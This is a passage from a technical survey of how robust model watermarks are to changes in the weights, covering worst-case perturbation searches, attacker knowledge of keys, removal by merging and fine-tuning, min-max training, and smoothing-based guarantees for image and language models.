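The expansion describes the loss near the original weights, so it may not hold for a random step long enough to break verification. In Chen and colleagues' models, the scores stayed flat and then collapsed, which no quadratic curve can reproduce. The collapse looks abrupt partly because each answer is marked right or wrong, so a score changes only when answers flip. With likelihood-based benchmarks, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found smooth landscapes. The true-positive rate similarly depends on whether detection scores pass a threshold. An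 owner should therefore apply the expansion to a smooth loss and measure the detection rate separately.

Saturated losses cause a larger error. For one trigger image with two possible labels, the usual training loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the gap between the model's raw scores for the agreed label and its rival. At a gap of 10, the model is almost certain, and the loss, its slope and its curvature are all about 0.000045. The label flips when the gap reaches 0, where the loss is 0.69. According to the second-order expansion, the gap would have to shrink by about 174 to reach that loss, but it actually has to shrink by only 10. An owner who relied on the expansion would overestimate the safe distance by a factor of about 17.

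Expanding the gap instead of the loss avoids this problem, because the gap's slope with respect to the weights does not vanish when the model becomes confident. For a hidden message, the owner can use the decoder's raw outputs instead of the rounded bits.

When the gradient is near zero, curvature limits the worst-case distance to about √(2m/λ₁). The formula m/‖g‖₂ ignores curvature, so it gives an enormous distance and makes a well-trained watermark look almost impossible to damage. With a margin of 1 and a largest eigenvalue of 200, the curvature limit is 0.1, the same distance as in the worked example, even if the gradient is exactly zero. The ratio of random to worst-case distance is then √(d · λ₁ / tr(H)), which is again 100 with the example's other numbers.

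The direction of a tiny gradient can also mislead. Wen and colleagues show that close to a minimum, it may point along one of the least curved directions. For example, suppose the loss is ½(100x² + y²) and the weights are at x = 0 and y = 0.001. The gradient points along y, where a step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.005, but the same step along x raises it by 0.5. An audit that followed this gradient would underestimate the damage by a factor of about 100. At the exact minimum, the gradient is zero and has no direction, so the one-step formula from the previous section would divide by zero.

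Sun and colleagues bound the error of a one-gradient estimate for losses that are convex near the original weights. For L2 steps that may change every weight, the relative error is at most of the order of r · λ/‖g‖₂, where λ is the largest curvature in the region. In the worked example, where the largest curvature is 200, this comes to 2 at the breaking distance of 0.1, so the bound does not guarantee that one gradient is accurate enough. A follow-up, *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (2021), searches in several steps. Recomputing the gradient helps because, after the first step, the slopes reflect the curvature along the way. The paper also defines separate indicators for the average and the maximum change in loss.

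## What an attacker must know, and what distance in weights leaves out

A worst-case test uses the owner's key to guide its search. A watermark that fails this test at a short distance is therefore fragile against an attacker who has the key, but it may hold up much better against an outsider. The difference depends on which parts of the key the search needs and how well an outsider can replace them.

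### Which secrets the search needs

When Qi and colleagues searched for damaging changes within fixed L2 budgets, they needed different secrets for each scheme:

| Scheme | Goal of the search | Secrets needed |
|---|---|---|
| WatermarkDM | Make triggered pictures look like those of a clean model | Trigger |
| SleeperMark | Push the decoder's output towards all zeros | Trigger and decoder |
| Cert-LAS | Make the private classifier recognise the pictures correctly | Private classifier |

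SleeperMark's 48-bit message is not in the table because the search pushes every bit towards zero, whatever the message is. Keeping the message secret therefore does not protect against this search.

Black-box verification can reveal part of the key. The verifier sends the trigger to a service whose operator may have copied the model. If the operator logs the prompts, they have the trigger. For WatermarkDM, the search also needs only a clean model, and anyone can download Stable Diffusion v1.4. SleeperMark's decoder, by contrast, stays with the verifier. The full Cert-LAS test avoids this leak because the verification authority runs it on its own copy of the suspect weights.

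### Guessing a private classifier

Cert-LAS depends on the secrecy of its classifier, but the default classifier is a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4. An outsider who guessed this could compute much the same scores as the verifier. An owner who wants secrecy needs a classifier that others can't reproduce, such as one fine-tuned on private data.

The owner can check how much the signal depends on that classifier by verifying with a different one. If the signal vanishes, an outsider who searched with the substitute would get scores with no trace of the watermark. This would suggest that outsiders can't find the damaging direction but wouldn't prove it, because they don't need the exact direction.

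In the linear approximation from the previous section, a step of length r at an angle φ to the gradient g raises the loss by r‖g‖₂ · cos φ. If cos φ is 0.1, the outsider needs ten times the worst-case distance. Cert-LAS without smoothing failed within an L2 budget of 0.2. Ten times that budget is 2, or about 0.00007 per weight. A random direction in Stable Diffusion's UNet typically has a cosine of about 1/29,300, so even a poor guess with a cosine of 0.1 is almost 3,000 times better aligned with the gradient.

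To measure this alignment, the owner would have to run the search with the substitute classifier and then verify the result with the real one. Swapping classifiers on an unchanged model doesn't measure it.

### A random shift as the secret

Christ and colleagues make the most detailed case for secrecy. Their watermark is itself a random perturbation, and they argue that an attacker who lacks the key cannot remove it without ruining the model. They limit what the attacker knows because, as they acknowledge, earlier work shows that a sufficiently strong attacker can remove any language-model watermark.

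A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. In this scheme, each score includes a fixed number called a bias. The owner adds to each bias a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The vector of these random numbers, Δ, is the key. A token with a positive key value becomes more likely wherever it could appear.

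A white-box verifier subtracts the original biases from the suspect model's biases and takes the inner product of the difference with Δ. For an unmodified copy of the watermarked model, this gives ‖Δ‖₂², which is about ε²n for a vocabulary of n tokens. For an independent model, it should be close to zero. The verifier declares a watermark if the inner product exceeds a set fraction of ε²n and the suspect model's biases are not too far from the watermarked ones.

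A black-box verifier adds up the key values of the distinct tokens in a text and compares the sum with a threshold. Watermarked text tends to contain more tokens with positive key values, so its sum is higher.

### Why removal without the key takes a large change

If an attacker adds a change u to the watermarked biases, the white-box score becomes

(Δ + u) · Δ = ‖Δ‖₂² + u · Δ.

An attacker who knows Δ can halve the score by subtracting half of Δ. Christ and colleagues assume that an attacker without the key knows only that the original biases are normally distributed around the watermarked ones, with standard deviation ε. To this attacker, u · Δ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖₂, whatever direction they choose for u.

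For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, whose square root is about 224, the key Δ has a length of about 224ε. An attacker who knows the key can halve the score with a change of length 112ε. Without the key, a change 22 times as long as Δ would halve the score only about once in five million attempts, and a change 112 times as long as Δ would halve it about one time in six.

By the theorem, the probability that an attacker produces an unwatermarked model within a distance of εn/√(log n) of the original becomes negligible as the vocabulary size n grows. Embedding the watermark moves the biases by only about ε√n, so removing it takes a change nearly √n times as large. As with random noise, this is because a direction chosen without the key barely overlaps with the watermark's direction.

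For the theorem, Christ and colleagues define the loss of quality as the L2 distance from the original biases instead of measuring text quality directly. Any model whose biases are far from the originals therefore counts as a bad one.

### Conditions for detection from text

A second theorem covers black-box detection. If the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer, and the text contains enough distinct tokens, the verifier detects the watermark with overwhelming probability. This holds under further conditions:

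- For a fixed share of those tokens, the modified model spreads its probability fairly evenly over the plausible choices.
- The original model also considers those choices plausible.
- The sum that turns scores into probabilities stays about the same.
- The key values of the tokens in the text are independent of one another.

The restriction to last-layer biases matters most in practice, because fine-tuning usually changes other layers too. Christ and colleagues argue that an attacker who succeeded by changing other weights could use the result to work out an equivalent change to the biases, but they leave a formal extension to future work.

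The proof also has a gap, because one step multiplies the key values by an upper bound as if they were all positive, when about half are negative. The conclusion may still be right.

The guarantee can be meaningless for texts of ordinary length. At ε = 0.3, it becomes meaningful only once a text has about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses in Christ and colleagues' experiments had fewer than 100.

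### Experiments with added noise

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two open language models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, which wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. They detected the watermark in at least 80 per cent of responses from the unaltered watermarked OPT-1.3B when ε was 0.5 or more. They plotted these results at false-positive rates of 1 and 5 per cent.

They then added Gaussian noise to the biases of the watermarked OPT-6.7B, with a standard deviation of one, two or five times ε. Another language model rated the text's quality out of 100 and gave unwatermarked text about 60.

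When the noise equalled the watermark strength ε, detection stayed above 80 per cent for ε of 0.6 or more. With noise of 2ε, quality reached zero at ε = 1, where detection was still at least 50 per cent. With noise of 5ε, detection failed for most responses, but quality was close to zero for any ε of 0.6 or more. Christ and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the modified models.

Under heavy noise, detection from text failed because the damaged models repeated themselves so much that most responses contained fewer than 20 distinct tokens. A verifier with access to the weights could probably still have identified these models, since for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, noise of five times ε typically changes the white-box score by only about 2 per cent.

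These experiments test random noise, so they provide little evidence about an attacker with better information. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) criticise the scheme on these grounds in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*.

### When the attacker knows the original weights

Gloaguen and colleagues also point out that no prominent open language model has biases in its last layer. An owner who uses the scheme has to add them, and an attacker can remove them. The attacker knows that the original biases were in effect all zero, and so has none of the uncertainty that the theorem requires.

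Any watermark is exposed in this way if its owner adds it to a model whose original weights are public. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) change the last layer's existing weights instead of adding biases. They state that the original weights must stay private, so their scheme doesn't suit models that are already public.

Merging a watermarked model with its unwatermarked original moves the weights straight towards the original. If the original makes up a share t of a simple average, the white-box score in Christ and colleagues' scheme falls by the same share. Merging therefore moves the weights in the direction that the attacker in the theorem can't find, and it requires no key or search. Gloaguen and colleagues used merging as a deliberately hard test, along with quantization, pruning and fine-tuning, and concluded that no existing watermark was durable against all of these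 changes.

Ordinary users also merge models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 merged models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Most merges combine fine-tuned versions of a released model, so they don't usually involve a private original.

An attacker can also learn the key from text the model generates. Christ and colleagues' watermark favours the same tokens in every context, and Bakshi and colleagues warn that outsiders can work out such a fixed preference from the model's outputs. OpenStamp makes this harder by varying the favoured tokens with the meaning of the preceding text.

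### GaussMark and later comparisons

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, also use random noise as the key, but add it to an internal layer that the model already has. An attacker therefore can't remove it by deleting an added part. If ξ is the noise, σ its standard deviation, and g the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to the original weights of that layer, the test score is

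ξ · g / (σ‖g‖₂).

If the text is independent of the key, this score follows a standard normal distribution exactly, whoever wrote it. A threshold of about 4.75 therefore gives a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶ over the random choice of key. The verifier needs both the key and the model's weights to calculate the gradient.

Block and colleagues prove this control of false positives, but they don't prove a theorem on removal like the one by Christ and colleagues. Their main robustness experiments change the text, for example by translating it into French and back, but not the weights.

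Bakshi and colleagues compared how well four watermarks withstand changes to the weights of Llama-2-7B. The fourth is a distilled watermark, which a model learns by imitating another model that favours certain tokens. The table shows the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The last two columns are for models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Scheme | No change, news text | 4-bit weights, news text | Fine-tuned, news text | Fine-tuned, replies to instructions |
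|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| Christ and colleagues | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 0.707 |
| GaussMark | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.775 | 0.301 |
| Distilled watermark | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.090 |

Rounding the weights had little effect. Fine-tuning weakened detection far more in replies to instructions than in news text, so an owner who tested only news text would miss most of the damage. On the replies, OpenStamp performed about the same as the scheme by Christ and colleagues, given the variation between runs.

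The ranking measures survival under ordinary modifications and doesn't account for an attacker who deletes the biases added by Christ and colleagues' scheme. The results also provide little evidence about performance at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶. OpenStamp's score in particular has no known distribution for unwatermarked text, so its verifier can't calculate a p-value.

### Whether an L2 limit is realistic

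A common objection to worst-case tests is that real attackers are limited by computing power, data and the quality they want to keep, rather than by an L2 budget. Bansal and colleagues reply that resisting an attacker limited to small changes is a minimum requirement, because a stronger attacker can make all the same changes and more.

The reply holds for an attacker who has the key. An attacker without it may be unable to find the damaging change, even when that change is very small, so a watermark that fails the test could still be useful while its key stays secret. Passing the test gives little reassurance whether or not the attacker has the key, because retraining can change the weights by far more than the test's budget.

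If one training step moves each of the UNet's 860 million weights by 0.00001, the L2 norm of that step is about 0.29, which is more than the smallest budget that Qi and colleagues tested. After 2,000 such steps in unrelated directions, the total change would have a norm of about 13, or 16 times the largest budget. The norm would be larger if the steps went in similar directions.

An attacker needs no key to retrain a model, and retraining can severely weaken a watermark. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked language models on German and mathematics. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, detection on text from the new subject fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 60 million tokens of web text, and all four watermarks they tested weakened.

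But a large change can also make the model useless to the attacker. Bakshi and colleagues replaced the last layer of a watermarked model with random weights and retrained only that layer. After 800 million tokens of training, the modified model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model (lower is better). An attacker who retrained more layers or used more data might do better.

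Published watermarks have repeatedly failed against attackers who know how the scheme works. Owners therefore also need to test attacks designed for their own scheme, however far those attacks move the weights.

### Large changes that leave the output the same

Distance is also misleading in the opposite direction, because the weights can move a long way without changing any output. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's calculation unchanged. Shuffling all the neurons in a layer whose weights are independent and centred on zero moves those weights by about 1.41 times their original norm. That is about 70 times the relative limit of 0.02 that Gan and colleagues use in training, yet a black-box test would give the same result as before.

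Rescaling can change the weights even more. In networks that use the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the output.

Rescaling also changes how far a model is from failure. Suppose a signal passes through two weights, both equal to 1. The smallest change to the weights that halves the output has a length of about 0.41. If the weights are 10 and 0.1, the output is the same, but lowering the smaller weight by 0.05 halves it. Relative to the length of the weight vector, the distance falls from 0.29 to 0.005. Two models with identical outputs can therefore get very different results in a worst-case test, and an owner could make a watermark look more robust by rescaling the network before the test.

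The white-box test by Christ and colleagues has a similar weakness. Adding the same number to every bias in the last layer doesn't change the model's probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But a large enough number moves the biases so far from the watermarked ones that the test rejects the model. The text is no worse, which contradicts the assumption that distance measures lost quality. The verifier can correct for this by subtracting each model's average bias from its biases before comparing them.

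Reordering neurons can likewise defeat a white-box test that reads weights at fixed positions, unless the verifier first matches the neurons to those in the owner's copy. Some owners use such symmetries to add watermarks. The method in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2024), which Block and colleagues cite, produces watermarked copies that work exactly like the original.

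## Training a watermark to withstand worst-case changes

Owners can also use the search for a damaging weight change during training. At each training step, the owner looks for a small change that makes the watermark fail, then adjusts the weights so that the watermark would still work after that change. Gan and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers in 2023. Their objective is

minimise over θ: L(θ, D_c) + α · max L(θ + δ, D_w), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε · ‖θ‖₂.

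Min-max training uses the highest watermark loss anywhere within the perturbation budget ε, rather than the loss at the current weights, L(θ, D_w), as in ordinary embedding. It is called min-max because the owner minimises a loss that contains a maximum.

Suppose training could end at either of two models that classify clean images equally well. The first has a watermark loss of 0.01, but a weight change within the budget can raise it to 2. The second has a loss of 0.05, and no weight change within the budget raises it above 0.1. The first model is better under the ordinary training objective, and the second is better under the min-max objective.

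### One training step

Because nobody can find the exact maximum, Gan and colleagues approximate it with the single gradient step described earlier. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images and compute the gradient of the ordinary loss, g = ∇L(θ, D_c).
2. Take a batch of watermark images and compute the gradient of the watermark loss at θ.
3. Scale that gradient to the length ε · ‖θ‖₂. The result is the perturbation δ.
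4. Compute the gradient of the watermark loss again, this time at θ + δ, multiply it by α and add it to g.
5. Discard δ and update the original weights: θ ← θ − η · g, where η is the learning rate.

To first order, the loss at the perturbed point is

L(θ + δ, D_w) ≈ L(θ, D_w) + ε · ‖θ‖₂ · ‖∇L(θ, D_w)‖₂.

Minimising it therefore lowers both the watermark loss and its slope. In the earlier approximation, the worst-case distance was m/‖g‖₂, the margin divided by the length of the watermark gradient. Min-max training increases this distance because a lower loss leaves a larger margin, and a gentler slope means that a weight change of a given size reduces the margin by less.

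If the perturbation budget were a fixed length instead of being scaled to the weight norm, training could make a network with BatchNorm appear more robust just by increasing the size of its weights. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten hardly changes its output in such a network, but it makes a perturbation of fixed length ten times smaller relative to the weights.

The main extra computation is the second watermark gradient. Gan and colleagues use 128 clean images for the ordinary loss, and 64 clean and 64 watermark images for the watermark term. If both watermark passes process all 128 images in the watermark term, each step processes 384 images, three times as many as a step with only the ordinary loss.

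### Why the first version weakened the watermark

At first, min-max training made the watermark easier to remove. After six removal attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, an average of 40 per cent of trigger images still received the agreed label with ordinary training, compared with 17 per cent with min-max training.

Gan and colleagues traced the problem to BatchNorm. During training, a BatchNorm layer subtracts the current batch's mean from each signal and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. The team had passed the watermark images through the network in batches separate from the clean images, so the layer normalised them using their own statistics. A deployed model instead uses stored averages that come mostly from clean images, and fine-tuning on clean images keeps those averages close to the clean statistics.

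For example, suppose a signal averages 1 on clean images and 3 on watermark images, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. In a batch of watermark images, a typical image is normalised to 3 − 3 = 0. With clean statistics, the same image is normalised to 3 − 1 = 2. The training would protect the watermark at values around 0, but the deployed model works with values around 2. Gan and colleagues found a clear difference of this kind in the statistics of their network's ninth layer.

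The correction computes the average and standard deviation from clean images and uses them to normalise the watermark images. With both min-max training and the correction, the success rate after the six attacks averaged 90 per cent. Without min-max training, the correction did not help, and the average was 37 per cent.

### Results against six removal attacks

For the main experiments, Gan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small images in 100 categories) and a 100-category subset of ImageNet. They used 80 per cent of the original training data to train the watermarked models and gave the rest to the simulated attacker. The budget ε was 0.02 for both CIFAR collections. For ImageNet, the main text gives 0.01 and the appendix 0.001.

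They compared min-max training with ordinary training, exponential weighting, and Bansal and colleagues' training with random noise. Exponential weighting makes the network rely on its largest weights, so that small changes matter less. They tested Bansal and colleagues' method only through the model's outputs. The table shows the watermark success rate (per cent) on CIFAR-10 with the "TEST" trigger, averaged over three runs. All four watermarks started above 99 per cent.

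| Removal attack | Ordinary training | Exponential weighting | Random noise | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.8 | 55.1 | 27.0 | 96.6 |
| Pruning inactive neurons, then fine-tuning | 74.6 | 63.2 | 54.2 | 98.4 |
| Pruning neurons sensitive to weight changes | 25.3 | 66.2 | 27.4 | 99.6 |
| Retraining guided by a fine-tuned copy | 48.1 | 48.9 | 29.2 | 90.8 |
| Moving along a path towards a fine-tuned copy | 16.6 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 84.7 |
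| Reconstructing the trigger and retraining | 21.0 | 29.2 | 19.8 | 68.6 |

The benefit of min-max training depended heavily on the trigger. The next table shows the average drop in success rate over the six attacks, in percentage points, for ordinary and min-max training.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the image | 59.2 → 10.1 | 80.3 → 15.1 | 78.2 → 39.4 |
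| Fixed noise on the image | 85.5 → 46.4 | 59.9 → 39.7 | 88.2 → 65.5 |
| Unrelated pictures | 75.5 → 6.2 | 78.2 → 20.2 | 51.1 → 7.4 |

Unrelated pictures worked well partly because they share no added pattern that an attacker could reconstruct. When the watermark used fixed noise, an attacker who reconstructed the noise could remove nearly all of the min-max watermark on all three collections.

The success rate alone can understate the benefit of min-max training because it doesn't measure how much removing the watermark damages the model. On the ImageNet subset with fixed noise, reconstruction cut the min-max watermark's success rate to 1.4 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 71.5 to 58.7 per cent. Removing the ordinary watermark the same way lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points.

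Min-max training lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.0 points on the ImageNet subset and by less than half a point on CIFAR-10, but the smaller MobileNetV2 lost 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. The six attacks lowered MobileNetV2's watermark success rate by an average of 30 points after min-max training, compared with 62 after ordinary training.

Gan and colleagues set no decision threshold, so their success rates don't correspond to a fixed false-positive rate (FPR). If an unmarked classifier with ten categories gives each trigger image the agreed label with probability 0.1, independently of the others, requiring at least 28 matches out of 100 trigger images keeps the FPR below 10⁻⁶. In the first table, the min-max watermark averages more than 28 per cent after each of the six attacks, while the ordinary watermark does so after only three.

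However, the same text or noise might cause even an unmarked model to put many images into one category. The matches would then not be independent, so the owner would have to measure the false-alarm rate on unmarked models.

### How far the protection reaches

Gan and colleagues also varied the budget on CIFAR-10, using the text trigger. The average success rate after the six attacks was 71 per cent at a budget of 0.005, 80 per cent at 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.02 and 88 per cent at 0.04. Accuracy stayed between 93.3 and 93.6 per cent. Gan and colleagues suggest that an owner choose the budget by testing against fine-tuning alone, because the best budget was similar for most attacks.

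Protection seems to extend beyond the relative distance of 0.02 used in training. Fine-tuning defeated the ordinary watermark at a distance of 0.14, seven times as far, yet the min-max watermark survived a long fine-tuning run almost intact. Gan and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a plot of the network's internal features. In the min-max model, the watermark images occupy a larger region, so moving them all back among the clean images may be harder. Protection beyond the training distance isn't guaranteed, and the experiment provides little evidence about kinds of changes that weren't tested.

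Training against changes to the images instead of the weights did not help the watermark survive fine-tuning. Its success rate after fine-tuning was 21 per cent with one standard method of this type and 46 per cent with another, compared with 57 per cent for ordinary training.

A stronger search might still find weaknesses that single-step training misses. None of the six attacks uses the owner's trigger set to search for the worst case. Gan and colleagues did plot the success rate along the gradient of the watermark loss, and it stayed high over a longer distance than before. But training uses the same kind of direction, so the plot can't rule out a damaging direction that a longer search would find. Searching in several steps during training may help, but each extra step requires computing another gradient.

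Min-max training had more mixed results in an independent comparison by Ngo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models watermarked with five schemes and found that none was consistently the best. The min-max watermark held up well at low learning rates in a vision transformer, an image classifier that normally has no BatchNorm layers. When the triggers were unrelated pictures, retraining on the original data clearly restored the watermark after fine-tuning at any of the three learning rates. Ngo and colleagues used 200 trigger images, half as many as Gan and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which may explain some of the difference in results.

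### A watermark from a single photograph

*Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023; presented at the ICLR conference in 2024) adapted worst-case training for owners who no longer have the training data. An OoD (out-of-distribution) image differs from those the model learned from.

The owner makes thousands of small images by cutting up and distorting one large photograph, such as a busy street scene. The owner then adds a trigger pattern to a tenth of them and gives those an agreed label. For the rest, the owner uses the existing model's predictions as the correct answers, which helps preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. The photograph and the trigger form the key.

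Yu and colleagues limit the perturbation separately in each layer:

‖v_l‖ ≤ γ · ‖w_l‖,

where w_l stands for the weights of layer l and v_l for the change to them. With γ = 0.1, a layer with norm 10 may move by 1 and a layer with norm 1 by 0.1, so the search can't spend the whole budget on one sensitive layer. On CIFAR-10, the total relative distance can also reach 0.1, five times the budget of Gan and colleagues. They apply the perturbation only in the first five of 20 epochs.

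The table shows the share of verification images given the agreed label after two removal attacks, for two triggers on CIFAR-10. The simulated attacker had a tenth of the original training data.

| Trigger and removal attack | Unmarked model | Without weight perturbation | With weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark, fine-tuning all layers | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Trojan square, fine-tuning all layers | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
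| Trojan watermark, resetting the last layer first | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Trojan square, resetting the last layer first | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Tests with ordinary fine-tuning make both triggers look more robust than they are. When the attacker replaced the last layer with random weights before fine-tuning, the watermark using the second trigger kept only about a quarter of its matches, even with weight perturbation. In a harder version of this test, where the attacker had all the original training data, weight perturbation raised the watermark's success rate by a reported 55.45 per cent for the first trigger but only 0.35 per cent for the second.

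Weight perturbation slightly reduced accuracy in Yu and colleagues' results, although they state that it does not affect the model's usefulness. The original classifier had an accuracy of 94.0 per cent. With the first trigger, accuracy was 92.6 per cent without weight perturbation and 91.0 per cent with it. With the second, it was 92.4 per cent without perturbation and 91.8 per cent with it.

The statistical test is a weak basis for an accusation. It compares the suspect model's raw outputs with those of one unmarked model, and the owner claims the suspect model if the outputs differ at a significance level of 0.05. A separately trained model could also produce different outputs, which would lead to a false claim. The share of agreed labels is better evidence, provided the owner compares it with the shares for many unmarked models.

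### Language models that classify text

In *Watermarking PLMs on Classification Tasks by Combining Contrastive Learning with Weight Perturbation*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied worst-case training to pre-trained language models (PLMs) such as BERT. Users usually add a layer to these models and fine-tune them to sort text, for instance film reviews into positive and negative. The model's owner can't know which labels a user will choose.

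The watermark therefore acts on the model's internal representation of a sentence. To embed the watermark, the owner inserts a rare word such as "cf" into some sentences and trains the model to represent them almost identically, far from ordinary sentences. Any layer a user adds later will then tend to give these sentences the same label. The verifier uses a chi-square test to check whether inserting the word changes the distribution of labels.

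Gu and colleagues also search for a damaging weight change during embedding, with a limit for each layer, and find one search step sufficient. Their fine-tuning tests could show little benefit, because most of the watermarks already passed with nearly 100 per cent confidence without the search. One exception was the model ALBERT on film reviews, where confidence rose from 93.5 to 100 per cent. The benefit was clearer when models were pruned after fine-tuning. Neither test included a search for the worst-case change, so the results don't show that one step is enough against a stronger search.

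"Success rate" here means the confidence level of the chi-square test, not the share of watermarked models detected. Unmarked models averaged between 32 and 54 per cent on a collection of news articles. Averages of this size are unsurprising, because if the trigger word has no effect, an ideal test gives confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, with an average of 50.

An FPR of 10⁻⁶ would require a confidence level of 99.9999 per cent, but a reported average of 100.00 per cent could be as low as 99.995 per cent before rounding. The test could still be strict enough. If half of 100 sentences have a certain label without the trigger and all 100 have it with the trigger, the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But the test would also flag an unmarked model that happened to react to the trigger word, so the verifier should try other rare words for comparison. The experiments cover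 only text classification.

### Generative models since 2025

Newer work extends the idea to generative models. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies it to image generators, using the fixed search step mentioned earlier. For language models, *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenMark, a scheme that trains against an estimate of the direction that erases the watermark.

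OpenMark biases the model toward certain words, depending on the ten words before them. A small private network determines these biases, and the owner trains it together with the language model so that the biases are easy to learn. To check a text, the verifier averages the private network's scores for the words in it.

Xue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text with the opposite preferences weakened the watermark especially fast. They use such text to estimate the damaging direction. Let L_anti measure how far the model is from having the opposite preferences. A step that lowers L_anti moves the model towards losing its watermark. The training objective penalises the fall in L_anti over one step of length r:

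L_sim(θ) + β · [L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − r · ∇L_anti(θ) / ‖∇L_anti(θ)‖)]

L_sim is the loss for learning the watermark, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a short step, the bracket is approximately r · ‖∇L_anti(θ)‖, so the penalty makes L_anti less steep in the direction that removes the watermark. Each training step takes three forward and backward passes through the model, but Xue and colleagues report that faster convergence offsets the extra computation.

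The table compares OpenMark with two other watermarks in LLaMA3-8B. One trains the model to imitate watermarked text, and the other does the same but updates only weights that fine-tuning tends not to change. The values are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Change to the model | Imitation | Imitation, stable weights only | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
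| 8-bit weights (INT8) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda method) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

OpenMark did best after merging and fine-tuning, but not after 8-bit rounding. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because OpenMark also uses a different watermark and starts with a higher detection rate.

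Xue and colleagues measured false positives more carefully than the classifier papers did. Their detector flagged 1.06 per cent of new human-written texts and 1.28 per cent of texts from the unmarked base model. The threshold's exact FPR matters when a verifier combines many texts. If the FPR per text is exactly 1 per cent and the texts are independent, requiring nine flagged texts out of 100 gives an overall FPR of about 8 × 10⁻⁷. At 1.28 per cent per text, the overall FPR would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶. With the same nine-text requirement, the verifier would still identify the model fine-tuned for 1,500 steps about 99 per cent of the time.

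*MarkTune* (2025) instead starts with a small version of GaussMark's random weight change, then trains the model to strengthen the watermark while preserving text quality. Under LoRA fine-tuning, its watermark faded no faster than GaussMark or a distilled watermark, and it remained detectable after 1,500 steps because it started out stronger. In the earlier formula, *MarkTune* increases the margin m, while OpenMark's penalty reduces the slope. An owner could in principle combine the two but would then need to test the result with a multi-step search that uses the key.

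## Guarantees that hold within a fixed distance

Robust training can make damaging changes harder to find, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exists. The available proofs rely on smoothing, in which the verifier adds random noise to many copies of the suspect weights, scores each copy and combines the scores. The guarantee covers only the combined score, so the suspect model's own score, measured without noise, may still collapse.

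### Why a small shift has a limited effect

The verifier makes copies of the model by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, so the copies are distributed around the original weights θ. If someone changes the weights by δ, the distribution keeps its shape but is centered on θ + δ. When δ is short compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that most copies could have come from either. A score based on the whole distribution therefore can't fall far.

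Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so one can rotate the axes until δ points along the first axis. The two clouds then differ only in their first coordinate, which is centred on 0 in one cloud and on ε, the length of the shift, in the other. The number of weights therefore does not affect the calculation.

Now take any group of bad models, such as those with a trigger accuracy below 90 per cent, and suppose that a noisy copy falls into this group with probability p before the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, the group that gains most from the shift consists of all models beyond a certain point on the first axis. Its probability rises from p to

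Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. No other group with the same starting probability can gain more.

Bansal and colleagues combine the scores by taking the median trigger accuracy of the noisy copies. The median stays at or above a given value as long as no more than half the copies fall below it. Setting the expression above to 1/2 gives p = Φ(−ε/σ), and therefore

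median after the shift ≥ the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile before the shift,

for every shift shorter than ε, in any direction.

With σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so the median trigger accuracy after the weights change is at least the 16th percentile before the change. If at least 84 per cent of the owner's noisy copies give the agreed label to 90 or more of 100 trigger images, no change shorter than 1 can push the median below 90. The bound is the 31st percentile when ε = 0.5 and the 2nd when ε = 2.

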